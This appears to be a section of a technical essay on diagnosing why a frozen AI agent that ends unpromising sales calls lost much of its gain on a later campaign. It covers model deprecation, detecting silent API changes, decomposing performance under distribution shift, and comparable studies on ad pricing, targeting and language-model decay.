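The stopping agent runs on a model that OpenAI hosts, so the researchers can't keep a copy. The checkpoint they used, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is still available as of early December 2026, but OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the model and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to test this agent on a third campaign unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity, which it may offer to some developers.

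The deadline for retraining is even closer, because OpenAI's self-serve platform stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. The company has already closed fine-tuning to anyone who hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. A team that wants to compare the frozen agent with one retrained from the same base model therefore has about a month to start that training. Three months' notice is shorter than the six months between the two sales campaigns, so a firm could plan a later test and lose the policy before the campaign begins.

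Other hosts have different retirement schedules. Microsoft lists fine-tuned GPT-4.1 deployments on its own service as ending one year after it stops offering training on the model. A firm can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and storing the weights itself. The study's Llama agent did much worse than the GPT-4.1 agent, but a firm could still run the same Llama agent in five years.

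A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each of them one model served by one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged a change when a day's average probabilities differed from the previous day's by far more than was usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and two were on the four hosted by Microsoft's Azure service. Two providers replied when asked about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

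Across all providers, the rate is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of at least one change in the six months between two campaigns. OpenAI's endpoints had no changes in 6.9 years of combined monitoring, but that is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year, or a 20% chance of at least one change in six months.

An unchanged model can also give slightly different outputs for the same input. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's probabilities for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated around a stable average. Providers process requests in batches, and both the other requests in a batch and the hardware can affect the arithmetic. These small differences can change a decision when a score is close to the policy's threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, a call that scores 0.898 on one run and 0.902 on the next gets opposite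 decisions. Scoring the same calls several times would show how many decisions flip for this reason alone.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses that sensitivity in a test that needs only the model's output text. The test uses prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model then changes which one is more likely. For the stopping agent, transcripts on which "quit" and "wait" are about equally likely would serve the same purpose. The paper also describes a 2025 fault in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at its peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A fault like that would corrupt part of a campaign, so a single check before the start could miss it.

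### Running the old calls again

The most useful safeguard against a changed system is to keep the first campaign's test set and run it through the system again when the later campaign is tested. The fall then splits in two:

fall = (old calls then − old calls now) + (old calls now − new calls now)

The first bracket measures the effect of changes in the system. In an invented example, the rerun keeps 104 of the 132 reserved sales instead of 110 and cuts time by 52% instead of 54%. The three-point agent's gain on the old calls is now 31%, so about 6 of the 21 points come from the system and the other 15 from everything else. Because both runs use the same calls, sampling error largely cancels. Even a few changed decisions are therefore evidence of a change in the system, provided they outnumber the decisions that usually flip between identical runs.

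The rerun is worth doing twice, once from the stored transcripts to test the model and its thresholds, and once from the recordings to test the transcription as well. The second run requires keeping the audio, which privacy rules may limit.

Manzoor and colleagues report no rerun, but an unannounced change to the model is unlikely to explain their result. Although the campaigns were six months apart, the researchers may have run both tests in the same week, because the agent only needed finished calls. The tests were less than seven months apart, since OpenAI's checkpoint dates from April 2025 and the paper from early November.

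Rerunning the agent on the same calls would not expose an inflated first score, because the new score would be inflated too. Exposing it requires unused calls from the first campaign. Recht and colleagues say that the creators of a data set would ideally split off two test sets at the start and keep one hidden for years, but they knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The sales study has no unused calls either, because its three sets include all 11,627.

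| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The interval for the fall includes zero | Bootstrap that resamples salespeople |
| Reused test data, or choice of the best variant | The chosen variant falls further than the others | Score the policy on unused calls from the first campaign |
| Later cases matched on a noisy measure | The match disappears on a second measurement | Match on one measurement and compare on another |
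| Changed transcription | The same recording gets a different decision | Transcribe calls from both campaigns with both systems |
| Changed definition of a sale | Cancelled contracts or callbacks count in only one campaign | Apply one definition to both campaigns |
| Different minimum call length | The success rate moves but the share of sales kept does not | Apply one minimum to both campaigns |
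| Changed model or software | Old transcripts get new decisions | Rerun the old test set at the later date |

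## Can the effects of customers, content and staff be separated?

Suppose the firm has checked for chance, changed records and a changed model, and the three-point agent still loses far more sales on the second campaign than on the first. The customers, conversations and staff all differ, and the firm can't tell from the campaign totals how much each contributed. Because 31 salespeople worked on both campaigns, it could use the records of individual calls to estimate how much of the increase in lost sales was associated with the change of staff. It could not separate the effect of the new customers from that of the six months that had passed, since every later call differs from every earlier one in both respects.

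Other firms also face overlapping changes. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company whose model predicted which customers would leave. The model did much worse on people who joined after a marketing campaign. Researchers found that two kinds of shift caused the drop, one of which was a change in the mix of customers.

### Dividing a fall into three terms

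Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a model's decline in performance into a part due to a change in the cases and a part due to worse performance on the same kind of case. The second part can be measured only for kinds of case that appear in both data sets, so they compare performance on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to cases that are common in both.

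Let p(x) be the share of first-campaign cases of kind x, and q(x) the share of later ones. The shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

Nobody can sample from this mix directly, but reweighting the real cases approximates it:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new cases and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a case of kind x is new. (If the numbers are unequal, the weights below need a correction.)
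2. Give each old case a weight proportional to π(x) and each new case a weight proportional to 1 − π(x). Cases that the classifier confidently places in their own campaign count for little.
3. Average the model's loss (a score for how badly it did on a case) over the old cases without and with weights, then over the new cases with and without weights.
4. Subtract each of these four averages from the next.

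If R₁(x) is the average loss on cases of kind x in the first campaign and R₂(x) the same in the later one, the differences add up to the whole change:

change in loss = [average of R₁ over s − average of R₁ over p] + [average of R₂ − R₁ over s] + [average of R₂ over q − average of R₂ over s]

In an invented example, successful calls come in two types. In type A the customer names their current electricity supplier within the first minute, and in type B they ask who is calling. The loss is 1 if the agent would have hung up on the buyer and 0 if not.

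| Type | Share of sales, first campaign | Share of sales, later campaign | Sales lost, first campaign | Sales lost, later campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Overall, the agent loses 3.6% of sales in the first campaign and 14.4% in the later one, a rise of 10.8 percentage points. The classifier gives a type-A sale a probability of 40 ÷ (80 + 40), or 1/3, of coming from the later campaign, and a type-B sale a probability of 60 ÷ (20 + 60), or 3/4. Weighting the first campaign's 80 type-A sales by 1/3 and its 20 type-B sales by 3/4 gives 26.7 and 15, a 64/36 mix. Weighting the later campaign's type-A sales by 2/3 and its type-B sales by 1/4 gives the same mix.

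On that mix, the agent loses 4.88% of sales at the first campaign's rates and 11.04% at the later ones. The three terms are:

- harder calls that were already familiar: 4.88 − 3.60 = 1.28 points
- worse results on the same type of call: 11.04 − 4.88 = 6.16 points
- calls more typical of the later campaign: 14.40 − 11.04 = 3.36 points

Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two terms for a changed mix can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them. Their sum is 4.64 points, and the other 6.16 points are attributed to worse results within types.

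### The shares depend on a convention

Plain reweighting does not require a shared distribution. Giving the first campaign the later 40/60 mix raises its lost sales from 3.6% to 6.8%, so the changed mix accounts for 3.2 points of the 10.8-point increase and worse results for the other 7.6. Changing the results first is equally valid. Applying the later rates to the original 80/20 mix gives lost sales of 8.8%, which attributes 5.2 points to worse results and 5.6 to the mix.

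| Convention | Changed mix | Worse results within types |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Change the results first | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Shared mix, p × q ÷ (p + q) | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Shared mix, smaller of p and q | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Every row is correct. Lost sales rose by 4 points in type A and 10 points in type B, and each figure in the right-hand column is an average of 4 and 10 with different weights. If lost sales had risen equally in both types, all the conventions would give the same figure.

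This lets managers choose the convention that supports the conclusion they want. One who wants to blame the customer list can say that the mix explains 52% of the rise, while one who wants to replace the agent can say 30%. The firm should choose a convention before looking at the results and publish the rates for each type, which are the same under either convention. Cai and colleagues found that the qualitative conclusions of their experiments were not very sensitive to the choice of shared distribution, though plain reweighting can be more sensitive to such choices, as it is here.

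### How the terms behave on known shifts

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they partly constructed. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the fall to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment (with a standard error of about 1 point) and 2.1 to the changed mix of people. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

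The relationship had appeared to change because the model lacked a variable whose distribution differed between the states. A salesperson's skill could have the same effect on a model given only transcripts.

In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Cases that were rare or absent in training accounted for 17.2 points of the fall in accuracy, which was nearly all of it. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, reweighting it was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

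In their satellite-image experiment, Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. One was an ordinary network, and the other had learned internal features that look alike in both periods. Each lost about 7 points of accuracy, and Cai and colleagues used each network's own features to divide its loss between a changed mix of images and a changed relationship between features and labels. The changed mix accounted for all of the ordinary network's loss, while the changed relationship accounted for three-quarters of the other's. Since both networks were given the same images, the division depends on how the data are represented as well as on the data themselves, which is also a concern when working with text.

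### A sequence of checks from credit risk

Wang's procedure for credit-risk models is meant to lead to a decision by the end. Its performance measure is the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. Validators work through four steps and stop as soon as the remaining fall no longer exceeds a set threshold, such as 20% of the original value:

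1. Confirm with a bootstrap that the fall exceeds the threshold by more than chance allows.
2. Set aside products or channels that exist in only one period, and reweight the rest to the later mix.
3. Reweight again so that the old borrowers' characteristics match the new ones', using a classifier of the kind that Cai and colleagues use.
4. Treat whatever remains as deterioration of the model, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

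Wang tested the steps on simulated data with known causes. When two products swapped shares from 70/30 to 30/70, KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. After the old data were reweighted to the later mix, the later KS was only 1.5% below the old one, so the changed mix explained almost all of the fall. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old data gave 20.7%, so the procedure correctly attributed the fall to the changed population. In a third case, the inputs stayed the same but their link to default weakened. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, while the reweighted old data still gave 75.4%, so the procedure correctly attributed the fall to the model.

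The classifier's AUC in that third case was 0.644, although it should have been near 0.5 because the two sets of inputs had identical distributions. Wang describes the value as close to uninformative. A firm that saw 0.644 without knowing the distributions were identical might well conclude that its customers had changed. It could guard against this by shuffling the campaign labels and retraining the classifier several times to see how high the AUC gets by chance.

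The stopping rule can also end the investigation too early. Suppose KS falls from 50% to 37%, a relative fall of 26%, and reweighting by product lowers the old figure to 46%. The remaining relative fall is 19.6%, just under the threshold, so the procedure stops and treats the fall as mostly due to business mix, even though the mix explains only 4 of the 13 points. The procedure also always changes the mix first, which is only one of the two possible orders in plain reweighting.

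The last step is a bigger difficulty for the sales study. The simulations contained no hidden variable, so the remainder was a problem with the model. On sales calls, the remainder would also include the effects of new salespeople's skill, competitors' prices and anything else missing from the data.

### Searching for the calls that got worse

An average can hide a group of customers on whom the agent failed badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests called SHIFT for finding such groups. The user first sets the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance worth attention, for example 5% of cases and 5 points of accuracy. SHIFT then uses one part of the data to search for a group with a large drop and the rest to test whether the drop is real. Without this separation, a long enough search would find some group on which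 the agent did badly by chance.

SHIFT tests separately for performance drops caused by changes in the inputs and by changes in the outcomes given the inputs. If it finds a group with such a drop, it then tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it.

SHIFT found a fixable cause of lost accuracy in a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a group containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency-department visits under both kinds of shift. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant drop, so the apparent difference between patients was partly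 due to measurement.

In a second case, a model of public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in about half of the new population. Updating the model only for the affected group, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUC from 69.2 to 74.8, while retraining it for everyone on all variables raised it to 73.0. The confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update may not be better, but it worked at least about as well and changed less of the model.

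These tests would be hard to use on the sales data because there are so few sales. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a change in outcomes confined to one group 56% of the time, while two general tests detected it 26% and 6% of the time. The sales study has only 132 reserved sales. If half of them were used to search for a group, one making up 5% of the other half would contain about three sales. The thousands of failed calls would allow a better search for groups on which the agent saves less time than before.

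Small samples also make the explanations less trustworthy. SHIFT flags a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out, and a small sample can rule out very few variables.

### Describing a conversation to the classifier

To use any of these methods on calls, the firm has to choose what x is. Whole transcripts almost never repeat, so using them would leave almost no shared cases. The usual solution is an embedding of the first 60 or 90 seconds, which places similar conversations close together. Singh and colleagues applied their group search to embeddings of online comments, with 768 numbers per comment, and detected drops in accuracy. To explain a drop, they would need concepts that people had defined in advance. For sales calls, these might include "asks who is calling" or "mentions a current supplier".

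If the embedding separates the campaigns too well, the comparison depends mostly on a small number of calls. Suppose the classifier gives 95% of the reserved calls a 2% chance of coming from the second campaign and the other 5% a 50% chance. Those 5%, about 122 calls, then get 57% of the weight. If the three-point agent's 22 lost sales are spread evenly, only about one of them is in those 122 calls.

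For the share of sales kept, the split between "worse results" and "changed mix" also depends on how finely x describes the calls. The frozen agent decides from the transcript alone, so two buyers who say exactly the same things in the first 90 seconds get the same decision in either campaign, apart from small numerical fluctuations. If x were the full transcript, results on identical sales could never get worse, and the entire fall would count as a changed mix. In the two-type example, the agent loses more type-A sales in the later campaign only because type-A buyers now say different things. A finer description of the same calls would move points from "worse results" to "changed mix".

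Counting lost sales per call instead of per sale avoids this. For the three-point agent, lost sales rose from 0.9% of all calls (22 of 2,438) to 1.6% (130 of 8,334). With this measure, the expected loss on a transcript depends on how likely such a call is to end in a sale, which can change between campaigns. A positive term for worse results would mean that the kinds of call the agent abandons now end in a sale more often than before.

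The three-term split works only for averages of a per-case score, so it doesn't apply directly to the study's headline gain, which is built from ratios. The firm could instead apply the split separately to lost sales per call and seconds saved per call.

### Staff and sub-brand as labels

Cai and colleagues also allow x to be metadata that the model never sees, such as the salesperson's identity or the customer's brand. Brand can't be used here because the first campaign went only to the main brand's subscribers and the second only to the sub-brand's. The decomposition is invalid when no value of x appears in both campaigns.

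Traits found among both brands' customers would work better. A mobile operator presumably knows each subscriber's monthly bill and how long they have been with the company. If some main-brand customers have bills as low as the sub-brand's, the firm could compare the agent's results on those customers with its results on similar sub-brand subscribers. Any remaining difference would still include the effect of the date, since the two groups were called six months apart.

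The sales staff of the two campaigns overlap only partly. Thirty-one people appear in both campaigns, 48 only in the first, and 122 only in the second. Reweighting cannot show how the agent would have done on calls from the 122 newcomers to the first campaign's customers, because the newcomers made no such calls.

### What the 31 returning salespeople could reveal

With salesperson identity as x, the three terms become a comparison that needs no classifier. Suppose, as an invented example consistent with the published totals, that the three-point agent loses 15% of the returning staff's sales in the first campaign and 22% in the second. The totals for all staff are 17% and 32%, so the 15-point rise splits as follows:

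- returning staff compared with everyone in the first campaign: 15 − 17 = −2 points
- the same people, first campaign compared with second: 22 − 15 = 7 points
- everyone in the second campaign compared with returning staff: 32 − 22 = 10 points

Replacing staff would have a net effect of 8 points, and 7 points would have occurred with the same people on the phones. Those 7 points include the effects of everything else that changed, including the customers, the offer, competitors' prices and the six months of experience those people gained.

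Comparing returning staff with newcomers isolates the effect of staff better because both groups worked on the same campaign. If the firm assigned leads at random in that campaign, as Manzoor and colleagues report it did in the first, both groups got the same mix of customers on average, and any difference in the agent's results larger than chance would explain comes from who made the call.

Random assignment makes the leads comparable across salespeople, but the customers who buy can still differ. A skilled salesperson may persuade hesitant customers whom a novice would lose, and the agent probably finds hesitant buyers harder to recognise early in a call. The agent could then lose a larger share of the skilled person's sales even if both people open their calls in the same way. Leaving out short calls also makes the remaining calls less comparable, because some salespeople are better at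 keeping an unwilling customer on the line for a minute. Comparing lost sales per assigned lead would avoid both problems, but it requires records of every lead.

The returning staff would also help explain changes in content. Within the second campaign, the firm could test whether a classifier can tell newcomers' transcripts from those of returning staff. Since the two groups' customers are alike on average, any reliable difference in wording comes from the staff. Comparing the returning staff's transcripts across the two campaigns would show how conversations changed when the salespeople stayed the same. The firm would then know roughly which changes in content came with the change in staff and which came with other differences between the campaigns, so it would no longer need to treat content as a separate third cause.

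There may be too few sales for firm conclusions. If the returning staff made sales in proportion to their number, they account for about 52 of the 132 reserved sales and 82 of the 405 later ones. The difference between their two results would then have a standard error of nearly 8 points and a 95% interval extending about 15 points either way, which is as large as the whole fall. For the difference between returning staff and newcomers in the second campaign, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, or more if sales by the same person tend to have similar outcomes. Analysing the agent's stored probabilities would make better use of the data, because they differ between a buyer the agent almost cut off and one it never came close to cutting off, even though both count as "kept".

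A better result on returning staff could also come from familiarity, because the agent learned from their calls. The firm could test this cheaply by training two more agents, one without the 31 returning staff's calls and one without an equal number of calls by people who left, and then testing both on the returning staff's later calls. If the agent trained on the returning staff's calls did better, part of their advantage would come from having their calls in the training data.

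### Who stays for a second campaign

The returning staff are not a random sample of the original team. Salespeople on commission who sell little have a reason to leave, and very good ones may get promoted. If the 31 who stayed talk to customers in a way that suits the agent, the fall among them will understate the fall the whole original team would have seen.

Which salespeople stay can also depend on luck. Suppose all 79 salespeople have the same true success rate of 5.5% and make 147 calls each, and the firm keeps the 31 with the best records. Chance alone would give those 31 a recorded rate of about 7.3%. In the next campaign their rate would return to 5.5%, and the drop would look like the effect of a worse customer list or a loss of motivation, although nothing had changed.

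The share of sales kept is less affected by this kind of luck, because the firm chooses which staff to retain by their sales, not by the agent's hypothetical decisions. In the published results for the reserved calls, the agent kept 84% of the sales made by the more successful half of the staff and 81% of those made by the less successful half. This is mildly reassuring, because it means a team that retained only its better sellers would not obviously look easier for the agent, although the less successful half made only 16 sales.

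A direct check is to compare the 31 staff who stayed with the 48 who left, using only the first campaign's reserved calls. Similar results would make the returning staff a more credible stand-in for the original team. The comparison can't rule out differences that appeared only later, for example if those who stayed were the ones who would adapt best to the sub-brand's customers. It also doesn't show whether the newcomers resemble the people they replaced.

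### Whether the observed differences are enough

Reweighting predicts a later result correctly only if cases that look the same in the data also behave the same. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this assumption on 680 studies across 65 sites, where different teams had repeated the same experiments on different people. They reweighted the result from one site to match the measured traits of the people at another, then compared this prediction with what the second site found. The 95% intervals from reweighting contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time, so differences in the measured traits didn't account for all of the differences between sites.

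More usefully, they also found that the unobserved shift was often no larger than the observed one, provided both were on a suitable standardised scale. A site whose people differed only slightly in measured traits usually differed only slightly in unmeasured ones. They explain the pattern with a model in which many small random disturbances affect everything about a population, measured or not.

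A firm could use this finding to widen its forecast for a new campaign. Suppose reweighting predicts that the agent will keep 80% of sales, and the measured features of the calls differ between campaigns by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. At 80%, the outcome of a single sale (1 if kept, 0 if not) has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the measured features explain little of that variation, an unobserved shift of 0.2 standard deviations could move the result by 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. The forecast would then be 72% to 88%, before allowing for sampling error.

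The rule may not hold for the sales campaigns. Moving to a cheaper sub-brand deliberately targets different customers, and a rival's price cut is a single large event, so neither resembles many small random disturbances. A price cut could leave the first minute of every call almost unchanged while making customers much less likely to sign. The word "often" also allows for exceptions, and with only two campaigns the firm can't check how common they are in its business.

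Lin and colleagues studied the same problem in language models. They note that a variable can be missing even when it is in the text, because turning text into numbers discards information. They used GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition maths problems to estimate its results on altered versions, correcting for observed differences. The estimates were somewhat too optimistic when the alterations were superficial, and more so when they changed the reasoning required. Most of the simpler text models used for the correction detected almost no difference between the original problems and the ones with changed reasoning. So if a classifier can't tell two sales campaigns apart, the campaigns may be alike, or the embedding may have lost their differences.

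They also derive a limit on how wrong a corrected estimate can be:

size of error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The firm can calculate two of these quantities. σ is the typical error when the observed features predict the loss, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which equals 1 when the two mixes are the same. The other three describe the missing variables and have to be assumed:

- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that they would explain.
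- C_D² is the proportion by which including them would raise the average squared weight.
- ρ measures how closely their effects on the loss and on the weights coincide.

In the two-type example, reweighting the first campaign to the later mix gives type A a weight of 0.5 and type B a weight of 3, so ν is 1.41. Since σ is 0.18, the product of ν and σ is 0.26. Reweighting predicted that the agent would lose 6.8% of sales, but it lost 14.4%. Missing variables could explain that gap of 7.6 points only if ρ × C_Y × C_D were at least 0.29. This would happen, for example, if they explained 29% of the remaining variation, raised the average squared weight by 29%, and had perfectly matching effects.

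The firm can judge whether that is plausible from variables it has. It might find that a salesperson's experience explains 10% of the remaining variation in which sales the agent loses. Experience alone could then account for the gap only if including it raised the average squared weight by at least 86%, which would take a large change in the team's experience. This calculation does not work for salesperson identity, because the 122 newcomers have no counterpart in the first campaign and C_D has no upper limit.

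## How have other unchanged models and policies fared on later data?

The three-point agent kept a little over 40% of its gain on the second sales campaign. Other unchanged models and policies have done much better or much worse. A pricing rule for online advertising kept 92% of its gain on a later season of auctions, while language models that predicted the popularity of Reddit posts lost most of their performance on newer posts. These results are hard to compare because the studies differ in what changed and in how they measured success.

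### Pricing rules on a later season

When a web page loads, advertisers bid for its ad space in an automated auction. The seller sets a minimum price, called a floor. Raising the floor brings in more money from advertisers who still buy, but if the floor exceeds the highest bid, the seller earns nothing from that space.

Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, tested 18 rules for raising price floors on auction logs from the advertising platform iPinYou. They first compared the rules on season two, which has 53.3 million bidding opportunities over seven days. They then applied them, with every rule and cut-off unchanged, to season three, which has 10.6 million over nine days. Between the two seasons, daily volume dropped from 7.6 million opportunities to 1.2 million, and the share that led to a displayed ad rose from 22.9% to 29.6%.

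They scored each rule by replay, as in the sales study. If the logged bid was b, the logged payment p and the new floor f, then

revenue = the larger of p and f, if b is at least f; otherwise 0

If an advertiser bid 250 and paid 70, a floor of 90 would have raised the payment to 90, and a floor of 260 would have lost the sale. The table gives the increase in revenue over the original floors for five of the rules.

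| Rule | Season two | Season three |
|---|---|---|
| Raise to the 75th percentile of floors if the bid is at least 100 above the old floor | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Raise all lower non-zero floors to the 75th percentile | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Raise to the median if the bid is at least 50 above the old floor | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| Add 20 to every floor | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Raise every floor by 30% | 6.9% | 4.0% |

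The gain fell for nine of the 18 rules, rose for five and stayed the same, to the precision published, for four. The best two rules stayed first and second. The best rule's overall gain fell by 3.8 points, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between days. Its daily gain in season three ranged from 40.0% to 61.2%.

This rule had an easier task than the stopping agent, though. It is applied after the bid is known, so it can avoid setting the floor above the advertiser's offer. In the season-three replay it lost almost no sales. The stopping agent has to judge after 30 seconds who might buy, and it loses a sale whenever it misjudges a buyer. The 30% increase, which ignores the bids, lost the most sales of any rule in season three (0.6%) and had the largest relative fall in its gain.

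The replay also assumes that advertisers keep bidding as before. If they noticed that high bids led to higher floors, they would have a reason to bid less. Shekhar and Howard calculate that the best rule's gain would disappear in season two if advertisers' reactions cut revenue by 32.3%, and in season three if they cut it by 30.5%. An exchange that has to set its floor before the bids arrive couldn't use that rule. Shekhar and Howard recommend a live experiment instead of a launch. They also show that several simpler procedures, including one that relies only on the later season's replay, would have picked the same rule but launched it immediately.

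### Targeting policies in later campaigns

Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2019), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, used a large field experiment to train seven machine-learning methods to target promotions at people who were not yet customers. They then tested the seven policies, unchanged, in a second field experiment, along with simple policies that treated everyone alike. This let them observe how people responded to the promotions each policy chose for them.

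The methods fall into three groups. Model-driven methods fit an equation that links people's characteristics to their responses. Distance-driven methods look up what worked for similar people. Classification methods predict the best action directly. When the training data were ideal, the model-driven methods did best. Their advantage vanished when the data had problems, including covariate shift and conditional shift. Simester and colleagues explain that these methods make better use of the information in the training data, so they are also more sensitive to its quality.

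A firm that chooses the method that performs best on held-out data from its first campaign could therefore choose the one whose performance drops most in the next. Fine-tuned language models may carry the same risk, since they can learn very detailed patterns in the training calls. The experiments did not test language models, so this is only an analogy.

Hitsch and Misra (2018), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation*, got a more stable result from catalogue mailings. A catalogue is worth sending if it increases a customer's spending enough to pay for itself:

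profit margin × (spending with a catalogue − spending without one) > cost of the catalogue

Indirect methods predict a customer's spending with and without a catalogue and subtract, while direct methods predict the difference itself. In an invented example, a customer would spend €43 with a catalogue and €40 without one, the margin is 40% and a catalogue costs €1. The catalogue is worth sending because it adds €1.20 in margin. If an indirect method overestimated spending without the catalogue by 2%, the predicted difference would be €2.20 and the predicted added margin €0.88, so the company would not send it.

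The direct methods typically earned more than the indirect ones, both on held-out customers from the original population and on data from one year later. The traditional approach, which targets customers by how much they are likely to spend, also often beat the indirect methods when done well, although Hitsch and Misra call its basis conceptually incorrect.

One study found that the ranking of methods held for a year, and the other found that it could fail to hold between two experiments. This may be because the catalogue firm was mailing people whose purchases it already knew, while the other experiments targeted strangers. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that profits were stable, since all the methods could have earned less in the later year and still finished in the same order.

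### Reddit posts and the cost of old training data

The worst result for language models comes from Cvejoski, Sánchez and Ojeda (2022), in *The Future Is Different*. They fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than today's language models, to predict how popular a Reddit post would become. The posts came from four forums, including two about politics and WallStreetBets, which is about share trading. The models did very well on posts from the training period that had been held back from training. On later posts, their performance dropped by about 88% on average, even in the best case.

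Popularity is especially unstable because it depends on what readers care about that week. A post about a particular share might attract thousands of votes during a trading craze and almost none a few months later. This would be conditional shift, because the same text would receive a different number of votes. Cvejoski and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on reviews, where models lost only a little performance over time. They suggest that this is because the products and restaurants being reviewed change slowly.

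Simple checks of the text would have given little warning. On WallStreetBets, the 30 most frequent words showed no discernible change between the first, middle and last eight weeks of a data set covering about a year. The changes became visible only when the researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and tracked each topic's share of the posts. A prediction model given these changing shares as an extra input performed 2% to 40% worse on later posts. It clearly outperformed the standard models, though, so the later posts were still predictable to some degree.

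Thomas and colleagues separated the effect of an outdated model from that of harder data by training a new language model for every year of three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. If L(s,t) is the loss (how badly a model predicts the next token) on text from year t for a model trained on year s, then

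excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

This is the increase in prediction loss from not retraining. Both models were trained on the same amount of data and are evaluated on the same test.

The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap widened. It was larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than in the reverse case. This may be because only the newer text can mention events from both periods. A firm always faces the harder case, since it trains on past data and applies the model to later data.

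Some of this change comes from how the text was collected, so the data could shift even if people's writing did not. The largest yearly change in the mix of websites came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the project that supplied the text, started visiting many more sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

### Recent scores predict the next one best

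Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 finished open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 12 collections of dated material. Six of the 19 are versions of other models on the list with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The tasks included classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering questions about company finances. The models and prompts stayed fixed, so any trend in a model's score came from the material.

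Such a trend can go either way. The two GPT-5.6 models' scores fell on one task and rose on another. In both cases, one year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. The same was true across the 19 models, and the prediction error grew steadily with the age of the score used.

The usual practice is to average all available test results, which gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose a model scores 80, 78, 75, 73 and 70 in five successive years, then 68 in the sixth. Predicting the sixth score from the average of the first five gives 75.2, which is 7.2 points too high. Using the fifth score instead gives an error of 2 points. Thomas and colleagues found that using the latest score rather than the average reduced the typical error by about a third for yearly predictions, a fifth for monthly ones, and 45% on a coding benchmark. For monthly data, statistical forecasting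 methods that model the trend reduced the error further.

Better forecasts can also help in choosing between models. With yearly data, methods that took time into account roughly halved the number of cases where the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one available. For monthly choices, using only the latest score predicted each model's score more accurately but didn't lead to better choices. Much of the error was common to all the models, so removing it didn't change their order.

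Scores become outdated faster in some subjects than in others. In another experiment, the researchers trained some models on all web text up to a certain year and others on only the last five years of it. The latest yearly scores correctly predicted which version would do better the following year 97% of the time. With five-year-old scores, accuracy fell to 51% on general web text, roughly chance, but stayed about the same on medical and scientific papers.

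Most of the dated material in the 19-model test is older than the models. The news questions, for example, end in 2020, and the Qwen and Gemma models that answered them date from 2025. The results therefore show how much a fixed model's score depends on the period a question comes from, but not directly how fast a model deteriorates after its release. The year-by-year training experiment is better evidence of deterioration, but it measures how well small models predict text, and slightly worse predictions might not change any decision.

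For the sales firm, repeating the latest result would give a forecast of 16% for the three-point agent on a third campaign, while averaging the two results would give about 26%. But campaigns, unlike years, are not evenly spaced, and the older result might be the better guide if the third campaign went back to the main brand's customers.

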